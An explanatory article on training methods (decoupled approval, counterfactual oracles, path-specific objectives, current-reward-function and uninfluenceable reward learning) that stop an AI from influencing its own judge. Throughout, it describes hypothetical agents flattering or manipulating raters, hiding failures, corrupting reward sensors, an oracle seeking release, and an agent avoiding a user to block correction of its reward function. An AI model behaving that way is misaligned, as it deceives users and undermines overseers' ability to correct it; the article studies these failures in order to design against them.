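# Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives: training methods that stop an action from influencing its own judge

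## How an agent can gain by influencing its judge

Decoupled approval and path-specific objectives are methods for training an AI system on judgements of its behaviour while removing what the system could gain by influencing those judgements. They belong to a small family of formal proposals, most published since 2014, that address the same problem. Training a system to earn good ratings rewards good work, but also anything else that raises the ratings.

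*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) illustrates the problem with a personal assistant. The assistant's designers want it to be useful, so they regularly ask the user to rate their satisfaction and train the assistant to raise the expected rating. The assistant can do that by serving the user well or by making the user easier to satisfy. Over time, the user might drift towards giving high ratings out of habit, or towards wants so simple that the assistant can always meet them. This can happen without anyone programming it in, because training reinforces any behavior that raises the ratings.

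Such training usually takes the form of reinforcement learning. An *agent* in some *state* of the world chooses an *action*, which leads to a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the result. The agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses actions, usually a neural network. A training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions followed by high reward become more likely. Most agents are trained to increase their total reward over many steps, so an action that brings no immediate reward can still be worthwhile if it leads to states where reward is plentiful. For the assistant, the state includes the user's mood and tastes, the action is a reply, and the reward is the rating.

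In this literature, an *incentive* is a fact about training and doesn't imply that a system has a wish or plan. Under the informal definition in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023), a system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases the reward it receives during training. A weak system, or one with little data, may never find the behaviour. Uesato and colleagues argue that the incentive is still a concern because a more capable system may find the behaviour later.

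Textbook reinforcement learning takes for granted that the reward measures what the designer wants. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and distinguish two quantities. The *intended reward* is the one that would encourage the agent to complete the task. The *observed reward* is the number that actually reaches the agent. Write S_t for the state at time t, Θ* for the settings of the intended reward function, and Θ_t for the settings of whatever reward function is running at time t. Then

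intended reward = R(S_t; Θ*)
observed reward = R(S_t; Θ_t)

Training uses only the second line. If the agent's actions can alter Θ_t, the agent can raise its observed reward without improving the state of the world.

### Three failures that look alike

The two rewards can come apart in several ways, and it matters a good deal which one is at issue, because the remedies differ.

An agent can increase its reward by changing its judge. Some versions of *Super Mario* contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making a particular sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Where people's feedback trains the reward function, the agent can increase its reward by influencing those people. This is called *feedback tampering*, and the assistant that makes its user easier to please is an example. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social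 media algorithms influence users' emotional state to generate more "likes", which would be a present-day case.

An agent can instead change what the judge sees without changing the judge. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The car is judged by the right standard, whether it is at the destination, but on false information. Similarly, an assistant could hide a failed restaurant booking from a user and get a good rating before the user finds out at dinner.

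An agent can also exploit a judge whose standards are wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) discusses an agent that Amodei and Clark trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The agent scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. It didn't change the scoring, which had always rewarded hitting targets.

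With human judges, a single reply can both exploit a bad standard and change the judge. Carroll and colleagues cite the observation that language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, and suggest that the tone may fool raters. Such a reply exploits a bad standard if the rater has always had a weakness for confident prose. It also changes the judge if it leaves the rater believing something false and the rater then marks later answers by that belief.

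The formal proposals address agents that change the judge, and some also address agents that change what the judge sees. They do not correct a judge whose standards are already wrong. Everitt and colleagues say that their design principles leave open the problem of specifying a good reward function, and Uesato and colleagues assume that the approval they start from is accurate. So none of these guarantees covers an assistant that flatters a rater who has always liked flattery.

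### Keeping an action away from its own judgement

The proposals all require that an action be unable to affect how it is judged, but they achieve this in different ways. A designer can judge with a copy of the reward function that the action cannot change, ask the rater about an action other than the one the agent carried out, or count only the effects of an action that do not come from influencing the judge.

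There is also an informal version, which we can call *rater separation*, in which a paid rater rather than the user scores the assistant's replies. The user's satisfaction never enters the reward, so the assistant can't raise its reward by winning over the user. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy to score well on people's judgements, comes close to this arrangement when the people are hired labelers. But the labelers also read the replies, which could influence them. Carroll and colleagues think that systems trained this way, absent other constraints, likely have an incentive to obtain labelers' approval by any means, including manipulation. Whether the assistant can still gain by influencing the rater depends on what a reply can do to the rater before they score it.

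The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an early form of the stricter idea in 2014. His essay, preserved online as Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, describes a human called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each action open to him, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A follow-up, Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, formulates this as choosing the action *a* that maximizes V(*a*), the extent to which the operator would consider *a* a good action upon reflection. Hugh should rate one action above another if he expects it to have better consequences, so Arthur only needs to look for the best-rated next step.

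Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. In the version where Arthur learns from examples, Hugh occasionally enters a rating, which can be for any moment and any action, including actions Arthur never took. Christiano claimed that Arthur "will make no effort to manipulate these judgments", unlike AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes its total future reward. Suppose Hugh rates an honest summary 7 and a piece of flattery 5, but being flattered cheers him up so much that he adds 4 to every rating he gives. An agent that collects its rating after acting gets 9 for flattery and 7 for the summary, so it learns to flatter. Arthur compares the ratings Hugh would give both actions in the same mood, so the summary scores higher whether that mood is ordinary (7 to 5) or good (11 to 9).

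The argument is weaker if flattery makes Hugh think better of flattery in particular. Then the highest-rated action depends on whether Arthur expects a flattered Hugh to do the rating, which depends on what Arthur expects himself to do. Christiano noted this dependence and wrote that he would not want to use this version in a high-stakes situation. Approval-direction also limits performance. At chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh thinks are good, which may not be the best ones, so he can play no better than the weaker of the two. Christiano hoped to raise this limit by giving Hugh more time, computers and assistants. He left open whether an agent built this way could be intelligent without internally pursuing goals of its own.

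### An oracle that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke reached a similar separation in a different way in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017). An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions, but it can still affect the world because people act on its answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst case, in which the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to release it, and release brings the highest possible reward. A milder version of this problem is the self-fulfilling prophecy, where a forecast of rising profits attracts the investors who make profits rise. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that for questions about risk we want the opposite, a prediction that people prove wrong after being warned.

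Their *counterfactual oracle* earns reward only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle produces an answer *o* about some quantity F, a chance device occasionally triggers an *erasure event*, E. In that case the answer goes to an automatic checker and no person ever sees it. The checker waits, measures F, and scores the answer. In all other cases the designers switch the oracle off with a reward of zero, and only then read what it wrote. The reward is therefore

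R = I_E × S(F, *o*)

where I_E is 1 if an erasure happened and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − *o*)², the negative squared error. A forecaster minimizes expected squared error by giving the average, so the oracle's best answer is *o* = E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the forecast. In that situation the forecast cannot move F. An answer that talks its readers into something earns nothing, because every world that contains readers pays zero. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) gives the same explanation in causal terms: the actual state of the world no longer influences the reward, so the incentive to influence the actual world disappears.

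Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this on a toy problem in which a small neural network had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the prediction, company number *i* made a profit of 26 − *i*. If the public did see it, profit became 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. A company that would otherwise have made 6 therefore made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. The network learned only from episodes in which its prediction was erased before anyone saw it, and its error on those fell to zero. Its published forecasts still had some error, because it was predicting what profits would be if nobody saw a forecast. An oracle scored on its published forecasts could instead be perfectly accurate by forecasting 10.5 for that same company, because publishing that number would make it come true (0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5).

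The design works only under three conditions. The automatic checker must be impossible to manipulate. The checker must also be able to settle the question in the real world, so if the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone must try the treatment even though the oracle's answer has been erased. Finally, after an erasure, nobody may ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer.

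### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

Each design so far assumes some limit on what an agent can corrupt, either that Hugh's good mood lifts all ratings equally or that the checker is secure. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that some such assumption is unavoidable. In their model, every state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a corruption function turns it into the observed reward. The function can represent any of the three failures. In their running example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reading.

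They measure failure by *regret*, the amount of true reward a policy misses compared with the best policy for someone who knew the truth. Suppose that any true reward function is possible, and any corruption function too. Then the worst-case regret of every policy is at least half that of the worst policy there is. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which a state with true reward *r* has true reward 1 − *r* instead, and in which the corruption differs in just such a way that the agent observes exactly the same rewards as before. The agent cannot tell the two apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it collects a total true reward of G over *t* steps in one world, it collects *t* − G in the other. Let M and *m* be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could reach in the original world. The highest in the mirror world is then *t* − *m*, and the regrets are

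original world: M − G
mirror world: (*t* − *m*) − (*t* − G) = G − *m*

They add up to M − *m* whatever the agent does, so one of them is at least half of M − *m*. M − *m* is the regret of the worst possible policy in the original world. Choosing the world where M − *m* is largest gives the theorem.

Suspicion alone therefore doesn't help the robot. It may decide that the shower reading is too good to be true and bake cakes instead, but for all it can tell, the cake reading is the corrupt one and it should be in the shower. Uesato and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the corruption always overwrites the feedback with a constant. If every reply's score is recorded as 10, whether the reply is good or bad, no algorithm can recover what the rater thought.

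The theorem is unsurprising, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge, because if every corruption function is allowed, the observed reward has no connection to the true one. More troublingly, they construct environments where an agent that reasons explicitly about corruption still does almost as badly as possible, even though only two states are corrupt and high true rewards are common. When 100 states could be corrupt, the agent loses 0.99 of true reward per step in the long run, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. This happens because an agent in standard reinforcement learning learns a state's reward only while it is in that state. If a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the agent gets no contrary evidence from other states.

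Their solution is *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, while the robot is in the kitchen, its owner might tell it what they think of it standing in the shower. Suppose that at most *q* states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent can then learn the true reward function in finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2*q* different states. In the second case it uses a majority vote, so three observing states are enough when one state is corrupt. Uesato and colleagues later applied the same principle to actions by having the rater judge an action other than the one the agent carried out.

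Decoupling still requires an assumption, because the impossibility result returns if every viewpoint may be corrupt in a consistent way. Assuming that at most *q* states are corrupt is plausible for a fault that depends on where the agent is, such as a wet sensor. Everitt and colleagues doubt that this assumption suits mistakes by the human evaluator. Such mistakes need not depend on the agent's location, since an owner who is wrong about showers will be wrong about them in every room of the house.

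## Reading incentives from a causal diagram

Whether an assistant can gain by influencing its judge depends on which quantities affect which others. A *causal influence diagram* shows these dependencies, with a node for each quantity that matters. By convention, a square *decision node* represents the agent's choice, a diamond *utility node* represents what the agent's training maximizes, and circular *chance nodes* represent everything else. An arrow from one node to another means the first causally influences the second. An arrow into a decision node, called an *information link*, means the agent observes that variable before it chooses. Arrows cannot form a loop, and no arrow leaves a utility node.

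Influence diagrams were first developed to help people make decisions. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) instead uses them to predict how a machine learning system will behave if training optimizes it for a given objective. More recent work, such as *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), uses the same three kinds of node.

Take Hugh again, with an assistant that collects its rating after he has read the reply. The decision D is the reply, either an honest summary or a piece of flattery. S is how well the reply does the task, J is Hugh's mood, and U is his rating. There are two routes from the reply to the rating:

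through the task: D → S → U
through the judge: D → J → U

The diagram shows what influences what, but not how much. A *structural causal influence model* adds the quantities. It gives each chance and utility node a function that computes its value from the nodes with arrows into it, plus random factors with stated probabilities. The decision node has no function until the agent's policy supplies one. Hugh's case needs no random factors:

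S = 7 for the summary, 5 for flattery
J = 0 for the summary, 4 for flattery
U = S + J

As before, flattery earns 9 and the summary 7, so the optimal policy is to flatter.

### What counts as an incentive to control something

The assistant's single reply changes both the task and Hugh's mood, so the total rating doesn't show what each contributes. Everitt, Fox and colleagues, in *Incentives from a causal perspective*, suggest imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy influences the world only through the variable we are interested in, and the other influences it in every other way. If the first copy makes a difference to utility, there is an *instrumental control incentive* on that variable. With two copies of the reply, Hugh's ratings would be:

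| | Mood as after a summary | Mood as after flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Task done as by a summary | 7 | 11 |
| Task done as by flattery | 5 | 9 |

A real assistant sends only one reply, so it can only get a rating of 7 or 9. The other two cells are hypothetical, but we need them to separate the routes. Under the optimal policy, the assistant sends the flattery and the rating is 9. If it still sends the flattery but Hugh has the mood he would have had after a summary, the rating drops to 5. The assistant therefore has an instrumental control incentive on Hugh's mood.

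The definition in *Agent Incentives* expresses this as a formula. There is an instrumental control incentive on a variable X, in a given decision context, if for every optimal policy π*

E_π*[U_{X_d} | pa^D] ≠ E_π*[U | pa^D]

Here pa^D is what the agent observes before deciding, and E_π* is the average when the agent follows π*. X_d is the value X would have if the agent had chosen *d*. U_{X_d} is the utility when X takes that value while everything else follows from the agent's actual choice. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) gives an earlier version of the definition, which makes explicit that a single alternative *d* is enough. For Hugh's mood, *d* is the summary, the left side is 5 and the right side is 9.

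The formula only requires the two sides to differ, so it also covers changes that would raise utility. The assistant has an incentive on S as well, because a flattered Hugh with a well-done task would give 11. The designer wants this incentive because it gives the assistant a reason to do good work.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive only on variables it can influence. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) used a broader notion, the *intervention incentive*, which an agent has on any variable it would profit from setting at will. Carey and colleagues objected that this includes things the agent cannot bring about. A chess program, for example, would always have an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation. Similarly, if sunshine cheered Hugh up, the assistant would have an intervention incentive on the weather, but no instrumental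 control incentive, because no reply changes the weather.

### The path criterion

We can often read incentives from a causal diagram without any numbers. Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a directed path (one that follows the arrows) runs from the decision to a utility node through X.

There can be no incentive without such a path, because the two sides of the formula are then equal. If no path leads from D to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent chooses, so replacing X with X_d changes nothing. If no path leads from X to any utility node, the replacement may change X but not utility.

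Conversely, for any diagram that has the path, at least one model that fits the diagram contains the incentive. The proof uses a model in which every variable on the path is 0 or 1 and copies the one before it, and every variable off the path is 0. The agent earns 1 by choosing 1. If X instead took the value it would have had after a choice of 0, that 0 would pass along the rest of the path and the utility would be 0.

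Removing either arrow on the judge's route therefore removes the incentive to influence Hugh's mood. Suppose we remove D → J, so that his mood depends on how he slept and is 0 or 4 with equal probability. The summary now earns 9 on average and flattery earns 7, so the summary is the optimal reply. Giving Hugh the mood he would have had after flattery changes nothing, because his mood would have been the same.

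Suppose we remove J → U instead. Flattery still lifts Hugh's mood by 4, but his mood no longer affects his ratings, so the summary earns 7 and flattery earns 5. The summary is optimal again, and changing his mood would not change its rating. In both cases the causal path through the task remains, and the assistant still has an incentive to do the task well.

Removing J → U still lets the assistant affect Hugh's mood as a side effect. For example, the honest summary might contain good news that lifts his mood by 3. *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (Carey, 2024) defines an *impact incentive* to cover such cases. An agent has one if every optimal policy moves a variable more than a chosen distance from where some baseline policy would leave it. If the baseline is sending nothing, which leaves the mood at 0, the good news creates an impact incentive on Hugh's mood. A diagram admits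 an impact incentive whenever the decision has a path to the variable and a path to some utility node, even if the two are separate. Of the two cuts, only removing D → J rules out both kinds of incentive.

That arrow is usually the harder one to remove, because a judge who reads a reply may react to it. Carey and colleagues discuss a content recommender that chooses posts to maximize clicks. The posts influence users' opinions, which in turn influence their clicks. They note that a designer can do little about the posts' influence on opinions, but can change the objective. The designer can reward the recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from users' original opinions, instead of for actual clicks. The recommender then gets no reward for changing opinions but is still rewarded for showing people posts they already want to see.

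Under this redesign, posts still change opinions, and changed opinions still change clicks. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, point out that an agent's incentives should be read from the diagram for which it is optimal. If training computes the reward as though an arrow were missing, the agent's incentives are those of the diagram without the arrow. Path-specific objectives are a general way to compute such rewards.

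### Reading a path correctly

A missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are, but a path means only that some numbers would produce it. Suppose a designer doesn't know how Hugh reacts to replies and draws both arrows on the judge's route to be safe. If every reply in fact lifts his mood by 4, the assistant can't gain anything through his mood by choosing one reply over another, so the incentive is absent despite the path.

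A path also doesn't show how strong the incentive is. Flattery that adds 4 points and flattery that adds a hundredth of a point have the same diagram. Everitt and colleagues regard this as both a strength and a weakness, because a designer can draw firm conclusions without measuring anything but can't use the diagram to compare two incentives. The designer must also know the causal structure, since leaving out a real arrow can make a dangerous design look safe. The designer already knows some of that structure, having chosen the objective and many of the agent's connections to the world.

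Even a correct diagram can mislead if one variable stands in for another. In the recommender example, suppose the click predictor was trained on people who had already scrolled through several posts. Its predictions would then include the effect of earlier posts on opinions, and the recommender could again score higher by showing posts that change people's opinions. Carey and colleagues conclude that the lack of an incentive on a variable means little in practice if another variable acts as its proxy. One remedy they suggest is to train the predictor on users who each saw only one post.

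Farquhar and colleagues summarize a related problem from Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives*, in which an agent may systematically influence a variable that is statistically related to its utility, even without an incentive to control that variable. In an example from Carey's thesis, a recommender might choose persuasive videos because users would have clicked on them anyway, but the videos would still change the users' preferences.

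So far the agent has made only one decision, but a conversation contains many. Carey uses a combination lock to show that whether one decision creates an incentive can depend on the policy the agent follows at the others. The code is 9-9, and the agent earns 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise. If it entered 9 first, the second digit determines whether the lock opens, so there is an instrumental control incentive on that digit. If it entered 8 first, nothing it does next can open the lock, so there is no incentive on the second digit.

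Carey gets around this by examining one decision at a time and treating the others as chance nodes. If no path runs from that decision through the variable to a utility node, no policy for the other decisions can create the incentive. For an assistant, the analysis has to include later ratings. If the first reply puts Hugh in a good mood that raises his rating of the second, there is a path through the judge even if he rated the first reply fairly.

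The thesis also extends the criterion from single variables to sets of variables. The path test is the same, and a path through any member of the set is enough. *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) expands the underlying models to include constraints on an agent's choices and recurring decisions. Its main purpose is to simulate digital economies and other complex systems.

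### Incentive and intention

An agent can have an incentive to control Hugh's mood and still behave honestly. Suppose flattery lifts his mood by only 1, so that it earns 6 while the summary earns 7. The summary is now the optimal reply, but a summary combined with a flattered mood would earn 8, so by the formula the incentive on his mood remains. The incentive means that the assistant would earn more if Hugh's mood were better, though it may have a better use for its one reply.

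*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines a notion of intention that comes closer to what the agent is trying to achieve. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good were that outcome guaranteed under it. Alice waters her plants intending to make them grow, because she would stop if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. He doesn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

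Let π be the policy the agent follows and π̂ an alternative. The agent intends the outcomes of a set of variables Y if

E_π[U] ≤ E_π̂[U, with Y fixed at the values π would give it]

and no smaller set would do. The full definition also specifies the random circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome, which don't arise in Hugh's case.

When flattery lifts Hugh's mood by 4, the assistant flatters and earns 9. If his good mood were guaranteed, the assistant would send the summary instead and earn 11, so it intends the good mood. When flattery lifts his mood by only 1, the assistant sends the summary and earns 7. Fixing his mood at 0 would not change this choice, because flattery would earn only 5. Fixing the task quality at 7 would change it, because flattery would then earn 8. The assistant therefore intends the quality of the work but not the mood, although the control incentive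 on the mood is present in both cases.

The same path criterion still applies to intention. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility, and that any diagram with such a path fits some model in which the agent intends the outcome. For intention, however, the diagram represents the agent's own beliefs. A designer who removes the path through the judge from the training objective has shown that a policy optimal for that objective gains nothing under it by influencing the judge. This does not show that the trained network's beliefs and goals match the designer's diagram.

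A network's beliefs are hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which fixes the outcome in advance and checks whether the agent changes what it does. They apply it to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player must collect a coin. One agent had been trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When the coin was put directly in front of it, the agent still went to the right-hand end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its behaviour, even though its training had rewarded getting the coin. An agent trained with coins in many places did change course, and so passed the test.

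The test is harder to interpret for language models. Ward and colleagues asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it complied. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives, but the added sentence may instead have revealed what the text was about or changed how the model weighed helpfulness against harm.

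### What the trained network may do anyway

The formal results describe policies that are optimal for an objective, but a trained network can behave differently. The first CoinRun agent learned to always run to the right, which earned just as much during training as looking for the coin. A language model could also differ from the optimal policy, since it might have learned to flatter from human writing before anyone rated its replies. Removing the incentive would stop later training from rewarding flattery for its effect on the judge, but wouldn't necessarily remove the habit. Everitt, Fox and colleagues treat incentives as one of several influences on behaviour, alongside limits on computation and the choice of learning algorithm.

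Whether a diagram shows an incentive can also depend on which part of a system we call the agent. Carey gives the example, which he credits to Christiano, of a *Q-learner*, a program that learns to estimate the reward each action will bring and picks the action with the highest estimate. If the utility node is the actual reward, the next state of the world lies on a path from action to utility, so the diagram admits an incentive to control it. If the utility node is the estimate, which the program computes from the current state and the action alone, the next state is off the path and the incentive disappears. Both diagrams describe the same program, so any harmful influence it has on the next state may be just as finely tuned to its objective when the diagram shows no incentive.

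Suppose a second network learns from Hugh's past ratings to predict a rating of 7 for summaries and 9 for flattery, and the assistant picks the reply with the higher prediction. In a diagram where the prediction is the utility, no path runs through Hugh's mood. The assistant still flatters him. The prediction for flattery is 9 only because flattery cheered him up in the past.

According to *Incentives from a causal perspective*, the single-decision criterion is safe to use if nothing else in the system adapts to the change being considered. The prediction network violates this condition. If Hugh stopped responding to flattery, new ratings would lower the network's prediction for flattery from 9 to 5, and the assistant would switch to summaries. A diagram of a system with a learned scorer therefore has to include how the scorer got its training ratings and what the raters had read before giving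 them.

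## Judging with a frozen or counterfactual reward function

Everitt and colleagues compare several training designs in one small example, a gridworld where the scorer can change while the agent acts. The agent moves around a board of squares, pushing rocks and diamonds. Its task is to bring diamonds, but no rocks, to a goal area. Two numbers determine what it earns at each step:

observed reward = Θ_diamond × (diamonds in goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in goal area)

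Each number has its own square on the board and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent stands there. The intended values are +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks, but the agent starts with the opposite. A user on the board corrects both numbers if the agent passes by. The designers rely on the agent to pass the user and stay off the two number squares, but nothing on the board forces it to do either.

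Suppose the agent can reach one diamond and two rocks. The most it can earn then depends on the two numbers:

| Θ_rock | Θ_diamond | Best collection | Observed reward per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
| −1 | +1 | one diamond | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | +1 | everything | 3 | −1 |

A standard agent maximizes the sum of its observed rewards, and each step's reward is calculated with the numbers in effect at that step. So the agent avoids the user, steps once on the diamond square to make both numbers +1, and pushes everything into the goal area. It earns 3 per step, although the user would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. In the causal diagram, the path responsible for this behavior runs from the action through the later reward function to the later reward.

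### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Jürgen Schmidhuber met this problem when designing *Gödel machines*, programs that can rewrite any part of their own code, including their reward function. His solution was to have the agent evaluate its plans with the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this *current-reward-function optimization*. At time *k*, the agent's objective changes as follows:

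standard: sum over future *t* of R(S_t; Θ_t)
current-reward-function: sum over future *t* of R(S_t; Θ_k)

The agent cannot alter Θ_k, which is already set when it chooses its action. Scoring future outcomes with Θ_k removes the arrows from later reward functions to the rewards the agent is maximizing. If diamonds are worth −1 today, the agent gains nothing by making them worth +1 tomorrow, because its plan still counts them at −1.

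The agent's reward function may still change tomorrow, and the agent will then plan with the new one. For example, it could push rocks into the goal area for a while, meet the user, and then push them out again to make room for diamonds. This self-contradictory behaviour is called *time-inconsistent*, and how the agent handles it depends on its design.

A *TI-considering* (time-inconsistency-considering) agent accounts for the fact that its later actions will follow whatever reward function it has by then. This leaves an indirect path, in which the present action affects the later reward function, which affects the later action, which affects a state that today's function scores. The initial function rewards gathering rocks. A correction would send the agent after diamonds, which would score worse under the initial function, so the agent avoids the user, leaves the number squares alone and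 gathers rocks. It has no incentive to inflate its reward, but it does have an incentive to prevent a mistaken reward function from being corrected. With one diamond and two rocks, the result is worse for the user than the standard agent's, at −2 per step instead of −1.

A *TI-ignoring* agent plans as if it will always pursue its current reward function. It doesn't account for future corrections, so no path runs from the later reward function to its objective. It heads for the rocks without avoiding the user, who corrects its reward function as it passes. It then plans with the corrected function and gathers diamonds. Orseau and Armstrong had used the same idea to make agents that don't resist interruption. In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) likewise aim for a seamless switch between reward functions, where the agent acts as though it did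 not anticipate the change.

The TI-ignoring agent gets the right answer here partly because the user is on its route, since it has no reason to avoid or seek a correction. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice between the two designs open, since it depends on whether designers are more worried about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to make deliberate ones. The learning algorithm may determine which kind of agent results, even if no one chose it for that reason. Some analyses suggest that Q-learning tends to produce TI-ignoring agents, while some variants of SARSA, a related algorithm that learns from the actions the agent actually takes next, tend to produce TI-considering ones.

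### Three assumptions about the reward function

These results rest on three assumptions, each of which corresponds to arrows missing from the diagram.

The reward function must be *private*, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This condition fails if others can inspect the reward function. An agent might then adopt one that looks more cooperative so that other agents treat it better.

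It must also be *uninformative* about how the world will develop. If the user's reaction to a change in the numbers reveals where more diamonds are, a TI-considering agent could gain by changing the numbers just to see the reaction. A TI-ignoring agent could not gain this way, because it plans as though it will never observe its future reward functions.

Finally, the reward function must be *state-based*, meaning that it scores the state of the world (here, the rocks and diamonds in the goal area) and not the reward numbers themselves. If today's function gave a bonus whenever both numbers were +1, an agent that scored every plan with today's function would still have a reason to set them both to +1.

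Everitt and colleagues expect these assumptions to often hold only partly, and recommend judging case by case how much that matters. The privacy assumption looks especially doubtful when the reward function is a person's opinion, because people act on their opinions in ways unrelated to scoring an agent.

### Learning a reward function without steering it

A TI-ignoring agent accepts corrections but can't prepare for them. An agent that tries to learn the right reward function can do both, but it may also be able to choose what it learns.

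*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the first answer as final. Becoming a banker gives a reward of 10, and becoming a doctor gives a reward of 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose a reward function by choosing which parent to ask. Even if asking the mother reduced the reward by 1 whatever her answer, the child would still ask her, because the resulting reward of 9 is greater than the 1 from asking the father.

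They call a learning process *uninfluenceable* if the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent cannot change. Write *h* for everything the agent has done and observed, and μ for a possible environment. Then the probability that R is the right reward function must have the form

P(R | *h*) = sum over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | *h*)

The agent's history serves only as evidence about which environment the agent is in. For example, if the parents always agree, asking either of them only reveals a fact that was already settled.

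A weaker condition, *unriggability*, requires only that the agent's policy not affect the reward function it learns on average. This still leaves room for manipulation. Suppose a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if that side wins. Before the flip, it can press a button that swaps the reward functions but not the sides. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half with or without the button, so the process is unriggable. The agent still benefits from pressing it, because it is then rewarded for losing, and losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning.

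Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example in a gridworld, training each agent 1,000 times with Q-learning. The mother stands two squares to one side of the agent, and the father stands one square to the other side. Money lies on one adjacent square and a stethoscope on another. Each move reduces the reward by 0.1. A standard agent adopts the first answer it gets. A second agent uses the answer the mother would give if it went straight to her, which counts as correct in the experiment.

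When the agents know that the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the second agent goes straight to the money and earns 9.9. The standard agent visits the mother first and earns 9.5, because knowing what she would say doesn't change its reward function until she says it. When both parents would say "doctor", the second agent collects the stethoscope for 0.9. The standard agent asks nobody, so its reward function stays an even mixture of the two careers, and it takes the money for a nominal reward of 4.9, which is −0.1 by the correct standard. In a third setting, all four combinations of answers are equally likely, which makes the process unriggable but still influenceable. The standard agent asks the father because he is closer. It expects 5.2 but averages 2.45 by the mother's standard, while the agent that goes to her averages 5.0.

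There are two ways to build uninfluenceable learning into the world of rocks and diamonds. One is *direct learning*, in which the agent tries to maximize the intended reward, R(S_t; Θ*), and treats what the user says as evidence about Θ*. The diagram no longer contains a running reward function that the agent could alter, and no arrow leads from the user's data to the reward. The data can affect the reward only through the agent's later decisions, so the agent's only reason to influence the data is to make it more informative. If the agent knows that the user is trustworthy, it goes to the user as soon as possible, learns that diamonds are the goal, and gathers them. If the board also contained an untrustworthy source, the agent would not change its estimate of Θ* based on what that source said.

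The difficulty is that the designer has to specify how the user's behaviour relates to Θ* and the intended reward. The agent never observes either, so it cannot learn the relation from experience. A common choice is to assume that users act roughly rationally to get what they want. A user whom the agent has deceived may not fit that assumption, and the agent would then misinterpret the data it had corrupted.

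The other design uses a *counterfactual reward function*. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, an agent told to maximize the reward function that someone will put in an envelope in an hour can write its own. The counterfactual design instead tells the agent to maximize the reward function that someone would have put there if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent then gains nothing by writing its own, because its own note is not evidence of what would otherwise have been in the envelope.

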